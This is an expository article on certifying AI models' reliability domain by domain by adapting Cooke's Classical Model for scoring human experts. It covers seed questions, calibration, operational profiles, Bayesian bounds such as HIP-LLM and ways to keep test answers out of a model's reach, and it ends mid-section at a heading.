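# Certifying AI Reliability Domain by Domain with the Methods Used to Score Human Experts

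## What scoring an expert involves, and what certifying a model would add

Structured expert judgment is a documented procedure for obtaining, scoring and combining experts' statements of uncertainty. Risk analysts use it when a decision depends on a quantity that nobody has measured, such as the failure rate of a reactor component or the toxicity of a new chemical in humans. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the Classical Model, the best-known version that tests its experts. The analyst asks each expert some questions with known answers, then uses the results to weight that expert's opinion on the questions whose answers are unknown.

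People now ask AI models the same kinds of questions and want some justification for relying on the answers. A certificate could provide this by stating that a named model meets a given level of reliability in a given domain (a defined set of tasks or questions), along with the chance that the statement is wrong. Cooke's Classical Model supplies several of the parts needed to issue such certificates, though he did not design it for that purpose.

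### Seed questions and target questions

People consult experts on questions they can't answer themselves, so they can't check what the experts tell them. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes how panels and high-level committees usually ask the public to trust the experts' credentials, because they have no record of correct predictions to show. An AI model's closest equivalent to a credential is its developer's name or a high score on a general test, and neither is much evidence that the model can answer the question at hand.

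In the Classical Model, the analyst prepares two sets of questions. The target questions are the ones the analyst needs the expert to answer. The seed questions come from the same field, and the analyst knows their answers, or will know them before the study ends, but the expert does not. The expert answers both sets in the same format, and the analyst scores the answers to the seed questions.

A study of the North American Great Lakes, described by Colson and Cooke, shows how seed and target questions fit together. Rothlisberger and colleagues wanted to know how much invasive species arriving by ship had harmed the region. They asked nine experts 41 target questions about such things as the commercial fish catch and the number of days anglers spent fishing. The experts forecast these figures for 2025 and estimated what the 2006 and 2025 figures would have been if the species had never arrived.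 Nobody can check the estimates for lakes without the species, but the actual 2006 figures existed, and federal agencies had not yet released them when the interviews took place. The analysts used those figures for 13 seed questions and scored the answers once the agencies' reports came out.

Seeds are not available for every subject. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, place expert judgment between questions physicists have already settled by measurement, such as the speed of light, and questions with no relevant measurements, such as the inclinations of a god. Experts are useful where theory and related measurements exist but the wanted quantity can't practically be measured. Goossens and Cooke, in *Expert judgement*, give the example of a toxic plume, whose spread can't practically be measured 50 kilometres from the source but can be at one kilometre. On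 this view, a subject with real expertise will always have something to build seeds from. Where an analyst can find nothing, Cooke and Goossens advise replacing the aim of a scientifically grounded consensus with a weaker one, such as a survey of opinion. A certifier who could find no seeds would have to decline the job.

All of this assumes that performance on the seeds predicts performance on the targets well. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) lists this among the method's main assumptions. Researchers have tested it on people, and the results need a separate discussion.

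### Calibration, coverage and informativeness

Suppose a woman drives to work every day, and each evening she predicts how long the next morning's drive will take. A single estimate of 30 minutes would not show how wrong she might be, so she writes down 24, 30 and 45 minutes as her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. A quantile is a value below which the answer will fall with a stated probability. She is therefore giving a 5% chance that the drive takes less than 24 minutes, a 50% chance that it takes less than 30, and a 5% chance that it takes more than 45. The range from 24 to 45 minutes is her 90% interval.

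After a hundred mornings, the colleague can compare her figures with the actual drive times. Coverage is the share of true values that fell inside the stated intervals. If 90 of the hundred drive times fell inside hers, her coverage is 90%, as she claimed. Calibration is a stricter test, because it compares all her stated probabilities with what happened. About five dr ​ive times should have fallen below her low figure, 45 between the low and middle figures, 45 between the middle and high figures, and five above the high figure. If all 90 of the covered drives had taken longer than her middle figure, her coverage would still be 90%, but her calibration would be poor, because she would be underestimating the drive nearly every day.

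She could be well calibrated and still not be much use. If she copied the same three figures every evening from last year's records, they could be well calibrated over the year but wouldn't help her decide which mornings to leave early. A neighbour who looks up the roadworks and the weather might write 27 to 33 minutes for one day and 40 to 52 for another, and be right just as often. The neighbour's intervals are more informative, meaning that they concentrate the probability on a narrower range. Colson and Cooke give the example of estimating the share of a population exposed to some hazard, where an interval from 0.03 to 0.90 rules out very little compared with one from 0.05 to 0.10. But anyone can write three figures close together, so the Classical Model scores both calibration and informativeness and multiplies the scores in a way that prevents very narrow intervals from making up for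 bad calibration.

Cooke counts how often the truth lands in each part of the expert's range, rather than measuring how far each middle figure lies from the truth. He explains in an interview, *Building on Foundations* (2021), that the questions in one study often come in different units. An error of a billion bacterial colonies cannot sensibly be added to an error of 25 micrograms of nitrogen per litre. Counts have no units, so they can be added across questions.

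Cooke now prefers "statistical accuracy" to "calibration" as the name for the first of his two scores. Analysts use the experts' figures as given, but Colson and Cooke explain that "calibration" leads people to think analysts adjust the answers, as a technician adjusts an instrument. The distinction matters more with AI models, because engineers often do correct a model's stated confidence, and a certifier has to know whether the score is for the raw output or the corrected one.

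### Where the method came from

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large study to treat experts' probabilities as scientific data. Cooke (2013), in *Uncertainty analysis comes to integrated assessment models for climate change*, describes its appendix on equipment failures, which tabulates the rates that 30 experts gave for 61 components, with many cells empty. The raw figures exposed, in Cooke's words from the interview, "very large differences between experts", which a summary would not have shown. Readers could now ask which experts to believe and how to combine their figures, but the study's method of turning the figures into distributions was too obscure to settle either question. A review panel set up by Congress found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, and in 1979 the Commission stopped treating the study's overall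 estimate of accident risk as reliable.

The next round of American reactor studies, finished in 1991, trained the experts in probability and asked them for distributions instead of single numbers. The analysts gave every expert equal weight and did not check whether the training had worked. In 1988, Cooke, Max Mendel and Wil Thijs had already proposed scoring experts against data, and Cooke's book *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) set out the full method. A joint European and American programme on the consequences of nuclear accidents applied it during the 1990s on a scale few later studies could afford, with 69 experts in nine panels, 2,036 questions and a fee of $15,000 for each expert. *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999) turned that experience into a standard protocol.

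By 2006 the Delft group had listed 45 panels with 521 experts. The largest share of the answers concerned volcanoes and dams. Other panels dealt with bacteria in chickens, SARS, space debris, option prices and falls from ladders. Public health agencies later adopted the method, as did climate scientists, who used it to study the melting of ice sheets. By 2018 there had been more than one hundred panels.

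Cooke derives the method's rules from four principles, which he considers necessary but not sufficient for any scientific use of expert opinion. Accountability requires that reviewers can see all the data and tools and reproduce the results. Empirical control requires that experts' numbers be checked against observation. Neutrality requires a scoring method that encourages experts to state what they really think. Fairness forbids the analyst to judge an expert before the results are in. In the interview, Cooke calls empirical control the most consequential of the four and ties it to Karl Popper's idea that a scientific claim must be open to refutation.

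The parties to a study accept the method before they know what it will produce. Anyone who later rejects the result has to show which principle the analysts broke, or name another they should have followed. A certifier could adopt this arrangement almost unchanged, with the developer, the buyers and the regulator agreeing on the rules before the test. Accountability would be harder to adopt. Hanea and Nane want analysts to publish all their questions, which does little harm when the panel will never meet again. But published questions can end up in the next AI model's training data, and then they no longer work as seed questions because the model may already have seen the answers.

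### Three misses in ten

How badly must an expert do before bad luck stops being a good excuse? Colson and Cooke work through a small case. An expert gives 90% intervals for ten quantities, so about one true value in the ten should fall outside. Suppose three do. If the expert's probabilities are correct and the questions are independent, each has a 0.1 chance of a miss, and the chance of three or more misses is one minus the chances of none, one and two:

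1 − (0.349 + 0.387 + 0.194) = 0.07

| True values outside the 90% intervals, of ten | Chance that a sound expert does this badly or worse |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.002 |

The 7% figure is a p-value, the probability of a result at least this poor if the hypothesis being tested is true. The hypothesis is that the expert's stated probabilities are correct, so dismissing every expert with three or more misses would wrongly dismiss 7% of the experts whose probabilities are correct. The Classical Model's calibration score is also a p-value, but it is computed from all the parts of the expert's range, not only from hits and misses. The calculation assumes that the outcomes are independent. If one snowstorm caused three of the commuter's late mornings, they are closer to one miss than to three.

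A certifier also needs to know how often unsound experts would pass, which the table doesn't show. Suppose the rule passes anyone with at most two misses in ten. By the same arithmetic, an overconfident expert whose "90%" intervals contain the truth only 70% of the time would pass 38% of the time, and one whose intervals contain it 80% of the time would pass 68% of the time. Human studies most often use ten seeds, partly because experts tire, and Cooke would end a one-to-one session after four hours at most. An AI model doesn't tire, so the number of questions a certifier can ask it is limited instead by the supply of good ones.

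### Weighting an expert and accepting a model

Cooke and Goossens use the p-value to measure how well the data support an expert's probabilities, and combine it with the information score to give the expert a weight. They write that "we are not rejecting expert hypotheses". Experts below a cut-off do get a weight of zero, but the analyst sets the cut-off wherever the combined forecast scores best, and an expert can fall below it merely because a better one is on the panel. In the Great Lakes study, the calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to less than one hundred-millionth. Two of the nine experts received all the weight, about 65% and 35%, but nobody certified them or disqualified the other seven.

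Certifying a model means deciding to accept it, whereas weighting experts only compares them with one another, so it yields an answer even when all of them are poor. In about a fifth of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, no expert reached a calibration score of 0.05, the level at which statisticians traditionally reject a hypothesis, and the analysts could still produce a combined forecast. If no model reached that level, a certifier should issue no certificate. A score above 0.05 doesn't prove reliability either. As Hanea and Nane point out, a test of this sort ends either with enough evidence to reject the hypothesis or without it, and ten questions will often be too few to reject a mediocre forecaster. The other experts on a panel may dilute that mistake, but everyone who relies on a certificate is exposed to all of it.

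Certifying a model also requires a stronger assumption about seed questions than weighting experts does. When critics doubt that the seeds represent the targets, Cooke usually asks whether they would give equal weight on the targets to an expert who did very well on the seeds and one who was wildly overconfident. Most people would not. That is a fair answer for weighting, which only requires that the better expert on the seeds is likely to be better on the targets. But a certificate gives a specific level of performance, and that level has to hold in use. If a model's 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time on the seeds but 75% of the time in use, the certificate is false, even though the models may still be ranked correctly. The Great Lakes analysts could also see their 41 target questions when they chose their seeds, whereas a certificate has to hold for questions that users have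 not yet thought of.

The protocol that Goossens and Cooke set out for human panels has 15 steps, nine of them before the first expert answers anything. It covers the choice of target and seed questions, a dry run, training, the interview, the combination of answers and the documentation. It has no step at which anyone passes or fails. No one appears to have published a complete scheme of this kind for AI models, so the following sequence is an adaptation, with the acceptance decision added:

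1. Name the exact version of the model, define the domain, and write down the claim to be certified.
2. Find seed questions that represent the domain and whose answers the model cannot have seen.
3. Fix the number of questions, the pass mark and the tolerable chance of error before the test begins.
4. Obtain the model's uncertainty in a set format, such as three quantiles, and fit any correction on separate questions.
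5. Compute the scores for calibration and informativeness.
6. Check the seed scores against answers in the same domain that become known later.
7. Test any neighbouring domain separately before extending the claim to it.
8. Issue the certificate or refuse it, and state what would bring it to an end.

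## Defining the domain and the claim to be certified

A certifier has to begin by writing down exactly what the certificate will claim. "Reliable in medicine" is too vague to test, because it could mean at least three things:

- The model answers medical questions correctly at a given rate, such as 95%.
- The model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.
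- The model will complete the next *n* medical tasks without a single failure.

A model can meet one of these claims and fall short on the others. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly but always reports 100% confidence is accurate but poorly calibrated. One that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but too inaccurate for most clinics. Cooke's calibration score does not measure accuracy, so a certifier who uses it needs a separate test of accuracy.

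### Runs of tasks without failure

If a model succeeds on 99% of tasks and its failures are independent, its chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Success rate per task | Chance of 10 tasks without failure | Chance of 100 tasks without failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Software engineers define reliability as the probability of operating without failure for a stated period in a stated environment. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adapts this definition to language models by counting tasks instead of hours. It defines R(*n*) as the probability that a model succeeds on all of the next *n* tasks, so ordinary accuracy is R(1). A doctor who checks every answer may only need to know R(1),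 but a hospital that runs a batch of 100 letters overnight needs to know R(100).

It also matters whether the *n* tasks are different or the same task repeated. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested AI agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58% of single attempts, and its score for succeeding on all 20 attempts at a task was 47%. If every task had the same 58% chance of success, 20 successes in a row would happen only about once in 50,000 times. The actual figure is much higher because the model nearly always completes some tasks and often fails at others. A company that repeats one task every day therefore needs to know whether the model is dependable on that task. If the company instead has 20 different tasks, picked at random from the same mix, the chance that the model completes all of them is about one in 50,000.

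### The operational profile

All of these figures depend on which tasks people bring. Software engineers describe this with an operational profile, a list of the kinds of task and the probability of each. John Musa set out the idea for software testing in 1993.

An older study of nine large IBM products shows why engineers needed it. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, recounts that about a third of the faults found in those products would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2, ten times as many. The number of faults therefore matters less than how often users run into them. In symbols, the probability of failure on the next task is

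P(failure) = Σ P(x) × F(x)

where P(x) is the probability that a user brings task *x*, and F(x) is the probability that the model fails at it.

Suppose a medical model answers 98% of questions about drug interactions correctly and 80% of questions about heart tracings. On a test with equal numbers of each, it would score 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 80% = 89%. On a cardiology ward where 10% of the questions concern drug interactions and 90% concern tracings, its accuracy would be 0.1 × 98% + 0.9 × 80% = 81.8%, and the chance of ten correct answers in a row would drop from 31% to 13%. Calibration can fail in the same way. If the model reported 89% confidence in every answer, its confidence would match its accuracy on the test but exceed it on the ward.

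A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions used to compare models, also has a mix of tasks, but its makers usually chose the mix for reasons other than matching ordinary use. Zhao compares hard benchmarks to driving practice, in which an instructor repeats difficult manoeuvres to find weaknesses. An acceptance test is more like the driving examination, which should resemble ordinary driving. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that extra attempts at the same questions cannot correct an unrepresentative mix.

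Zhao gives an example of a claim precise enough to test, about a customer-support model that handles billing disputes for a specified population of customers. Each conversation counts as one task, and giving materially wrong advice or disclosing private account details is a failure of severity 3 or higher. The certifier accepts a named version of the service only if the upper 95% confidence bound on the rate of failures at that severity or higher is below 2.5%. In Zhao's invented test result, the estimated rate is 1.8% but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the certifier does not accept that version. The true rate may well be below 2.5%, but the evidence isn't strong enough to show it.

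Usage logs are the obvious source for the profile, but rare tasks appear in them only a few times, and privacy rules limit what a certifier can read. When the logs leave the profile uncertain, Zhao suggests working with a range of plausible profiles. If the certifier of the medical model knew only that drug interactions make up between 10% and 50% of questions, they could safely claim 81.8%. A claim of 80% would hold for any mix of the two kinds of question, because an average can't fall below its lowest component, but it would not cover a third kind that nobody tested.

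### How HIP-LLM turns test results into bounds

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call their method HIP-LLM, short for hierarchical imprecise probability for large language models. It combines test results, an operational profile and the assessor's prior beliefs to produce a range for the model's reliability instead of a single figure.

The assessor first divides the tasks into domains, such as coding and law, and each domain into subdomains, such as Python and C++ within coding. HIP-LLM treats domains as independent, so results in coding do not change the estimate for law. It treats subdomains within a domain as dependent, so good results in Python raise the estimate for C++. The researchers argue that coding and law draw on different skills, while two programming languages share many. Independence between domains is an assumption, and whether a score carries over from one domain to another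 needs a separate test. An assessor who thinks two domains are related can make them subdomains of a larger domain.

The assessor then gives the model N tasks in each subdomain and counts C successes. The method is Bayesian, which means that it starts from a prior belief about the success rate and revises it in light of the results. Two numbers describe the prior belief for a domain: the expected success rate, μ, and the number of past observations that this expectation is worth, ν. If both were fixed, the revised estimate for a subdomain would be

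(C + μν) / (N + ν)

In the full method, μ and ν are also uncertain, and all the subdomains in a domain share them. Results from one subdomain change the likely values of μ and ν, which changes the estimates for the other subdomains. Statisticians call this partial pooling. It helps most where a subdomain has few results of its own.

People rarely know their prior beliefs precisely, so HIP-LLM lets the assessor supply a set of them. Suppose an assessor expects a success rate between 80% and 90%, and thinks this expectation should count as much as 30 to 100 observations. The model then succeeds on 45 of 50 tasks. Under the simplified formula, the most pessimistic of these beliefs gives an estimate of 83.3% and the most optimistic gives 90.0%. If the model had succeeded on 4,500 of 5,000 tasks, the range would be 89.8% to 90.0%, and the choice of prior would hardly matter.

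HIP-LLM then uses the operational profile to weight the estimate for each subdomain by its share of use, and adds the results to get a success rate for the domain. It combines the domains in the same way to get a rate for the whole model. Raising that rate to the power *n* gives the chance of completing *n* tasks without failure. HIP-LLM repeats the calculation for many priors from the set and reports the lowest and highest results. If the true rate in the 50-task example could be anywhere from 83.3% to 90.0%, the chance of ten successes in a row would be between 16% and 35%, and a cautious certifier would use the lower figure.

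### What the experiments found

The researchers tried HIP-LLM on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, which newer models have since overtaken. They used two Python programming benchmarks to represent the coding domain and two reading comprehension benchmarks, BoolQ and RACE-H, to represent reasoning. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H has multiple-choice questions from high-school exams.

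GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost the same on BoolQ but far apart on RACE-H. The researchers varied the share of RACE-H in the reasoning profile from 10% to 90%. Simple weighted averages of the raw scores show how much this matters:

| Model | BoolQ | RACE-H | Reasoning, if 10% of tasks are like RACE-H | Reasoning, if 90% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 55.2% | 87.3% | 58.8% |
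| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.0% | 84.0% | 89.4% | 84.6% |

A buyer whose questions mostly resemble BoolQ could reasonably choose either model, but GPT-4o would be a poor choice for one whose questions mostly resemble RACE-H. None of these profiles came from real users. For their main results, the researchers weighted each benchmark by its number of questions, which made reasoning 85% of the assumed use. They describe this weighting as a stand-in until someone has better data.

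Their results for runs of tasks need some caution. They report that all four models have an 80% to 87% chance of success on the next task. The raw scores and weights in the same paper imply about 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which fits, but only about 68% for GPT-4o. Over ten tasks, an 81% success rate gives a 12% chance of no failures, while a 68% rate gives a 2% chance. A certifier should recompute such figures from the counts before relying on them.

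The definition of success also affects the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on one coding benchmark rose only from 47.1% to 49.4% when it got three attempts at each problem and any success counted. The difference was much larger in the Thinkingbox benchmark of business tasks, where Kimi K3 solved 94% of tasks at least once in 20 attempts but scored only 18% when every attempt had to succeed. A certificate therefore has to state how many attempts the model gets and who picks the successful one.

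### Simpler statistical treatments

HIP-LLM builds on two earlier papers that apply statistics to AI testing. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. If a model answers a share *s* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(s(1 − s)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions on the test, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population. A certificate needs generalized accuracy because users will ask questions that weren't on the test.

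Miller also corrects for questions that come in groups. DROP, a reading benchmark, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, so one misread passage may lead to several wrong answers. Correcting for this roughly tripled the standard error on DROP. But Miller's method takes the test's mix of questions as given and relies on having many questions.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) addresses the shortage of questions with a method developed at the UK AI Security Institute, which uses partial pooling and can handle evaluations with fewer than 20 results. On the same four benchmarks, Luettgau and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 47% of coding questions and 84% of reasoning questions. Because the test had 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, a plain average would be about 78%. HiBayES puts the overall figure midway between the two domains,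 at about 65%. Luettgau and colleagues consider the midpoint more intuitive, but the right figure for a user depends on how much coding that user does.

HIP-LLM adds the explicit profile, the set of priors and the prediction for runs of tasks. It also criticizes HiBayES for using uninformative priors, which is not quite fair, since Luettgau and colleagues describe the HiBayES priors as mildly informative.

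The simulations do not show that HIP-LLM is more accurate. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues invented a system with a true success rate of 58.6%, generated 1,900 test results and supplied the correct operational profile. HiBayES gave a central estimate of 57.5%, with a 90% interval from 54.6% to 60.1%. HIP-LLM gave central estimates from 57.4% to 58.2%, with a slightly wider interval from 54.5% to 61.0%. A much simpler Bayesian method without pooling gave 57.8%. With ten times as much data, the differences between the methods were negligible. So for a single domain with thousands of questions, a certifier could use Miller's error bars and weight the results by the operational profile. The more elaborate methods are worth the extra effort when a domain has several related subdomains with few questions in each, and when the certifier has real prior knowledge.

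### Tasks that affect one another

Raising a success rate to the power *n* is correct only if the tasks are independent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore limit HIP-LLM to models that start each task in a fresh session, with no memory of earlier tasks. Many people don't use models that way. A programmer may keep one session open all day, and an agent (a model that takes actions with software tools) builds on its own earlier work, so one early mistake can spoil all its later work.

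In an extreme case, a model might complete all ten tasks in nine sessions out of ten and fail all ten in the other. Its success rate is 90%, so the usual formula, which assumes independent tasks, gives a 35% chance of ten successes in a row. The actual chance of a session without failure is 90%. A certifier who tested 100 tasks in ten sessions and treated them as independent would also be far too sure of the 90%. The standard error is about 9.5 percentage points, not 3, because the test contains only ten independent results.

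The HIP-LLM researchers tested for memory effects by asking 300 BoolQ questions in one continuous session and measuring the stored conversation as it grew to about 201 kilobytes. They then raised the assumed BoolQ success rate from 91.5% to 94.0% and 94.5%, and the reliability estimates rose smoothly. Raising the rate changes how often the model succeeds but not whether its failures cluster, so the result is weak evidence that the method handles dependent failures.

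*Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up that accounts for clustering more fully. It assumes that a session moves between hidden states, each with its own success rate for each kind of task, and that the next state depends only on the present one. The method infers the states from the order of successes and failures. Experiments with Claude and OpenAI models, using sessions assembled from benchmark questions, suggest that ignoring dependence between outcomes can make reliability estimates overconfident.

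A certifier can avoid part of the problem by counting a whole session as one task, as Zhao does with the billing conversation. Separate sessions are more plausibly independent than the steps within one, but the result is less informative because it doesn't show where in a session things go wrong. For an agent, the task would be the whole assignment, and the certifier would have to count harmful side effects as failures even when the final answer was correct. Zhao considers a full method for agents an open problem.

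### How finely to divide a domain

A certificate for "medicine" is useful to more people than one for "reading heart tracings", but it can hide a serious weakness. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes work by Keller and colleagues, describes results for 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The chemistry questions were harder for the models than the physics or biology questions. A single certificate for "science" would overstate how well the models serve chemists.

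Whether a split is worthwhile depends on the gap in success rates between the parts and on how much the mix varies between users. Moving 80% of the tasks from BoolQ to RACE-H lowers GPT-4o's score by 0.8 × 35.7, or about 29 percentage points. The same change lowers Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by about 5 points, because its two success rates are close. A certifier might reasonably issue one reading-comprehension certificate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but require two for GPT-4o.

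The categories people normally use may not be the right way to divide a domain into subdomains. In the NIST results, the difficulty that question writers assigned was only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. A certifier could run a pilot test to look for weak areas, then set the subdomain boundaries before the real test begins. Drawing the boundaries after seeing the final results would let a developer leave out whatever the model got wrong.

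Narrow domains also have drawbacks. Each needs enough questions of its own, and users may not know which certificate covers their question. Partial pooling reduces the number of questions needed, but it can also conceal the weakness the certifier is looking for. Suppose a model gets 11 of 20 questions right in a new subdomain, or 55%. If results from neighbouring subdomains suggest a rate of 90%, and the method gives that rate the weight of 30 observations, the simplified formula gives an estimate of 76%. This estimate is sensible if the subdomains really are similar, but badly misleading if they aren't. The certificate should show the raw count for each subdomain next to the pooled estimate.

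The definition of a domain has to cover users' wording, languages and document formats as well as the subject, because a model's accuracy can vary widely even within a very narrow subject. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, altered the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by as much as 76 percentage points. Two hospitals could ask the same medical questions in different formats and get very different results.

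## Choosing the test questions

Once a certifier has defined a domain, they need questions from it whose answers they can check. Analysts who work with human experts have rules for choosing seed questions, and most of them also work for AI models. The hardest rule to follow is that the examinee must not already know the answer.

### Good seed questions for people

Hanea and Nane sort seed questions in two ways. A domain question concerns the same subject as the target questions, while an adjacent question concerns a neighbouring subject. A prediction asks for a figure that nobody can look up yet, and a retrodiction asks for one that somebody has already recorded. They rank the four combinations like this:

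| | Prediction | Retrodiction |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Most desirable | Reasonably desirable |
| Adjacent | Reasonably desirable | Last resort |

As an example of a domain prediction, they imagine experts in November 2019 estimating the percentage of unvaccinated children in Europe from 2015 to 2018. Those years are over, but the experts can't look up the answer because the only source for it is a World Health Organization report due in December. The target question is the percentage in 2030.

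Whether a seed is domain or adjacent depends on the target. Confidential reports on Salmonella outbreaks in Dutch provinces give domain questions if the analyst wants to estimate infections in those provinces, but adjacent ones if the estimate is for the whole European Union. Sometimes only adjacent seeds exist. The parasite *Bonamia ostreae* was new to the oyster *Ostrea chilensis*, so analysts had no data on the pair and wrote seeds about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) also prefers domain questions but notes that they can be harder to write.

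Colson and Cooke warn against almanac questions, such as the population of Venice. They cite 1988 work by Cooke, Mendel and Thijs in which experts did no better than other people on such questions, and the experts' scores did not predict how well they did in their own field. Hemming, Hanea and Burgman later tested deliberately irrelevant questions. A good seed question makes the expert combine several uncertain quantities, as a target question does. To estimate how many chickens in a province caught an infection last year, a vet has to think about flock sizes, infection rates and how many farms run tests. Almanac questions would be even worse for testing an AI model, which can recall far more published facts than any person.

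Hanea and Nane also want seed questions to have exactly the same format as the target questions. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging the dependence between quantities.

This rule excludes many ready-made AI tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists the answer instructions for a large set of benchmarks. MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, requires a single letter as the answer. BoolQ requires "Yes" or "No", and Natural Questions requires as few words as possible. A doctor who wants the model to estimate a range for a patient's recovery time learns little from its score on multiple-choice questions.

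When a panel covers several disciplines, Hanea and Nane advise choosing a balanced set of seeds from all of them or, if the budget allows, running a separate panel for each discipline with its own seeds. They advise this because nobody yet knows how well experts extrapolate to a neighbouring field. They also suggest asking a couple of specialists to help write the seeds and then keeping those specialists off the panel. By the same logic, a certifier who uses AI to write or screen questions should not use the model being tested.

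### How a model can already have the answer

An analyst can stop a human expert from looking up the answer to a retrodiction by being present, in person or on a video call. If all the seeds are predictions, the analyst doesn't need to be there. A certifier can stop a model from looking up answers by switching off its search tools, but can't remove what the model learned in training.

A model can answer many test questions from memory. BrowseComp questions are supposed to require long web searches, but *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of them correctly in at least one of four attempts with every tool switched off. The model need not have seen the test, because broad knowledge of the world is enough to answer many of the questions. In finance, according to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), training text often includes both the news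 that a company took out a loan and later articles about the jump in its share price, so an apparent forecast of the jump may come from memory.

A model with search tools may also find the test online. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with six sets of medical questions in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. On one set, MedMCQA, the agent Tongyi Deep Research found web pages that gave away the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from another set, MedQA. This changed overall scores by at most 4%, partly because the agents could have answered many of the questions anyway.

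A model can legitimately look things up during the test if it will have search tools when people use it. But a published test question often appears online next to its answer, whereas a user's question usually doesn't. A certifier has four main ways to keep the model from finding the test answers.

### Outcomes later than the training cutoff

The safest method is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait for the outcomes. Nobody has to guard the answers, and the model can use all its normal tools. But the results may take months or years, by which time the developer may have replaced the model.

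To save time, researchers often use events that have already happened but fall after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data supposedly ends. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that this is risky, because developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may be out of date and do not guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. One version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October.

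The model's release date is a safer limit, provided that the developer doesn't update the model afterwards. Even then, the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer adds to each conversation, can contain newer facts. Claude's system prompt reportedly mentioned the US presidential inauguration of January 2025, although the model's training data ended in November 2024. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a way to check a model's training cutoff by measuring how well the model predicts the wording of texts from different dates. For a model trained on text up to 2020, the predictions became steadily worse for texts from later years.

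If the model has search tools, the certifier must also hide later web pages from it. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that search engines' date filters often let later information through. They took 393 settled forecasting questions and limited each search to pages from before the question opened. Google still returned at least one page that gave away the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 55%. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the results included a missile database first published in 2017 that its owners had updated through 2023.

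The researchers then measured how much such pages help, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. On 93 yes-or-no questions, the model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that revealed or strongly hinted at the answer. El Lahib and colleagues recommend giving the model a stored copy of the web from the right date, but did not test this.

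Sometimes the choice of question gives away the answer. Suppose someone in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. An examiner in 2025 could use this question because her death in 2022 settled it. But a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100, so a model given the 2025 test date can infer that the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting data set and at least 10% in another. They propose using a question only if the examiner could have checked every possible answer by the date of the test.

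### Unpublished records

According to TU Delft's online course page *Questions of interest and calibration questions*, seeds in human studies usually come from official data that isn't public yet. Hospitals, insurers and factories hold many records of this kind. A certifier can use them immediately, and a model can't find them by searching the web. A company certifying a model for its own work can use its past cases, which are likely to match the domain closely.

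But the owner has to agree, and privacy law may restrict what the certifier can put in a question. Records from one hospital describe only its patients, so the results may not hold elsewhere. Outside reviewers can't check the answers, which conflicts with Cooke's principle of accountability. An independent auditor with access to the records would partly solve this.

### Statistics that nobody has printed

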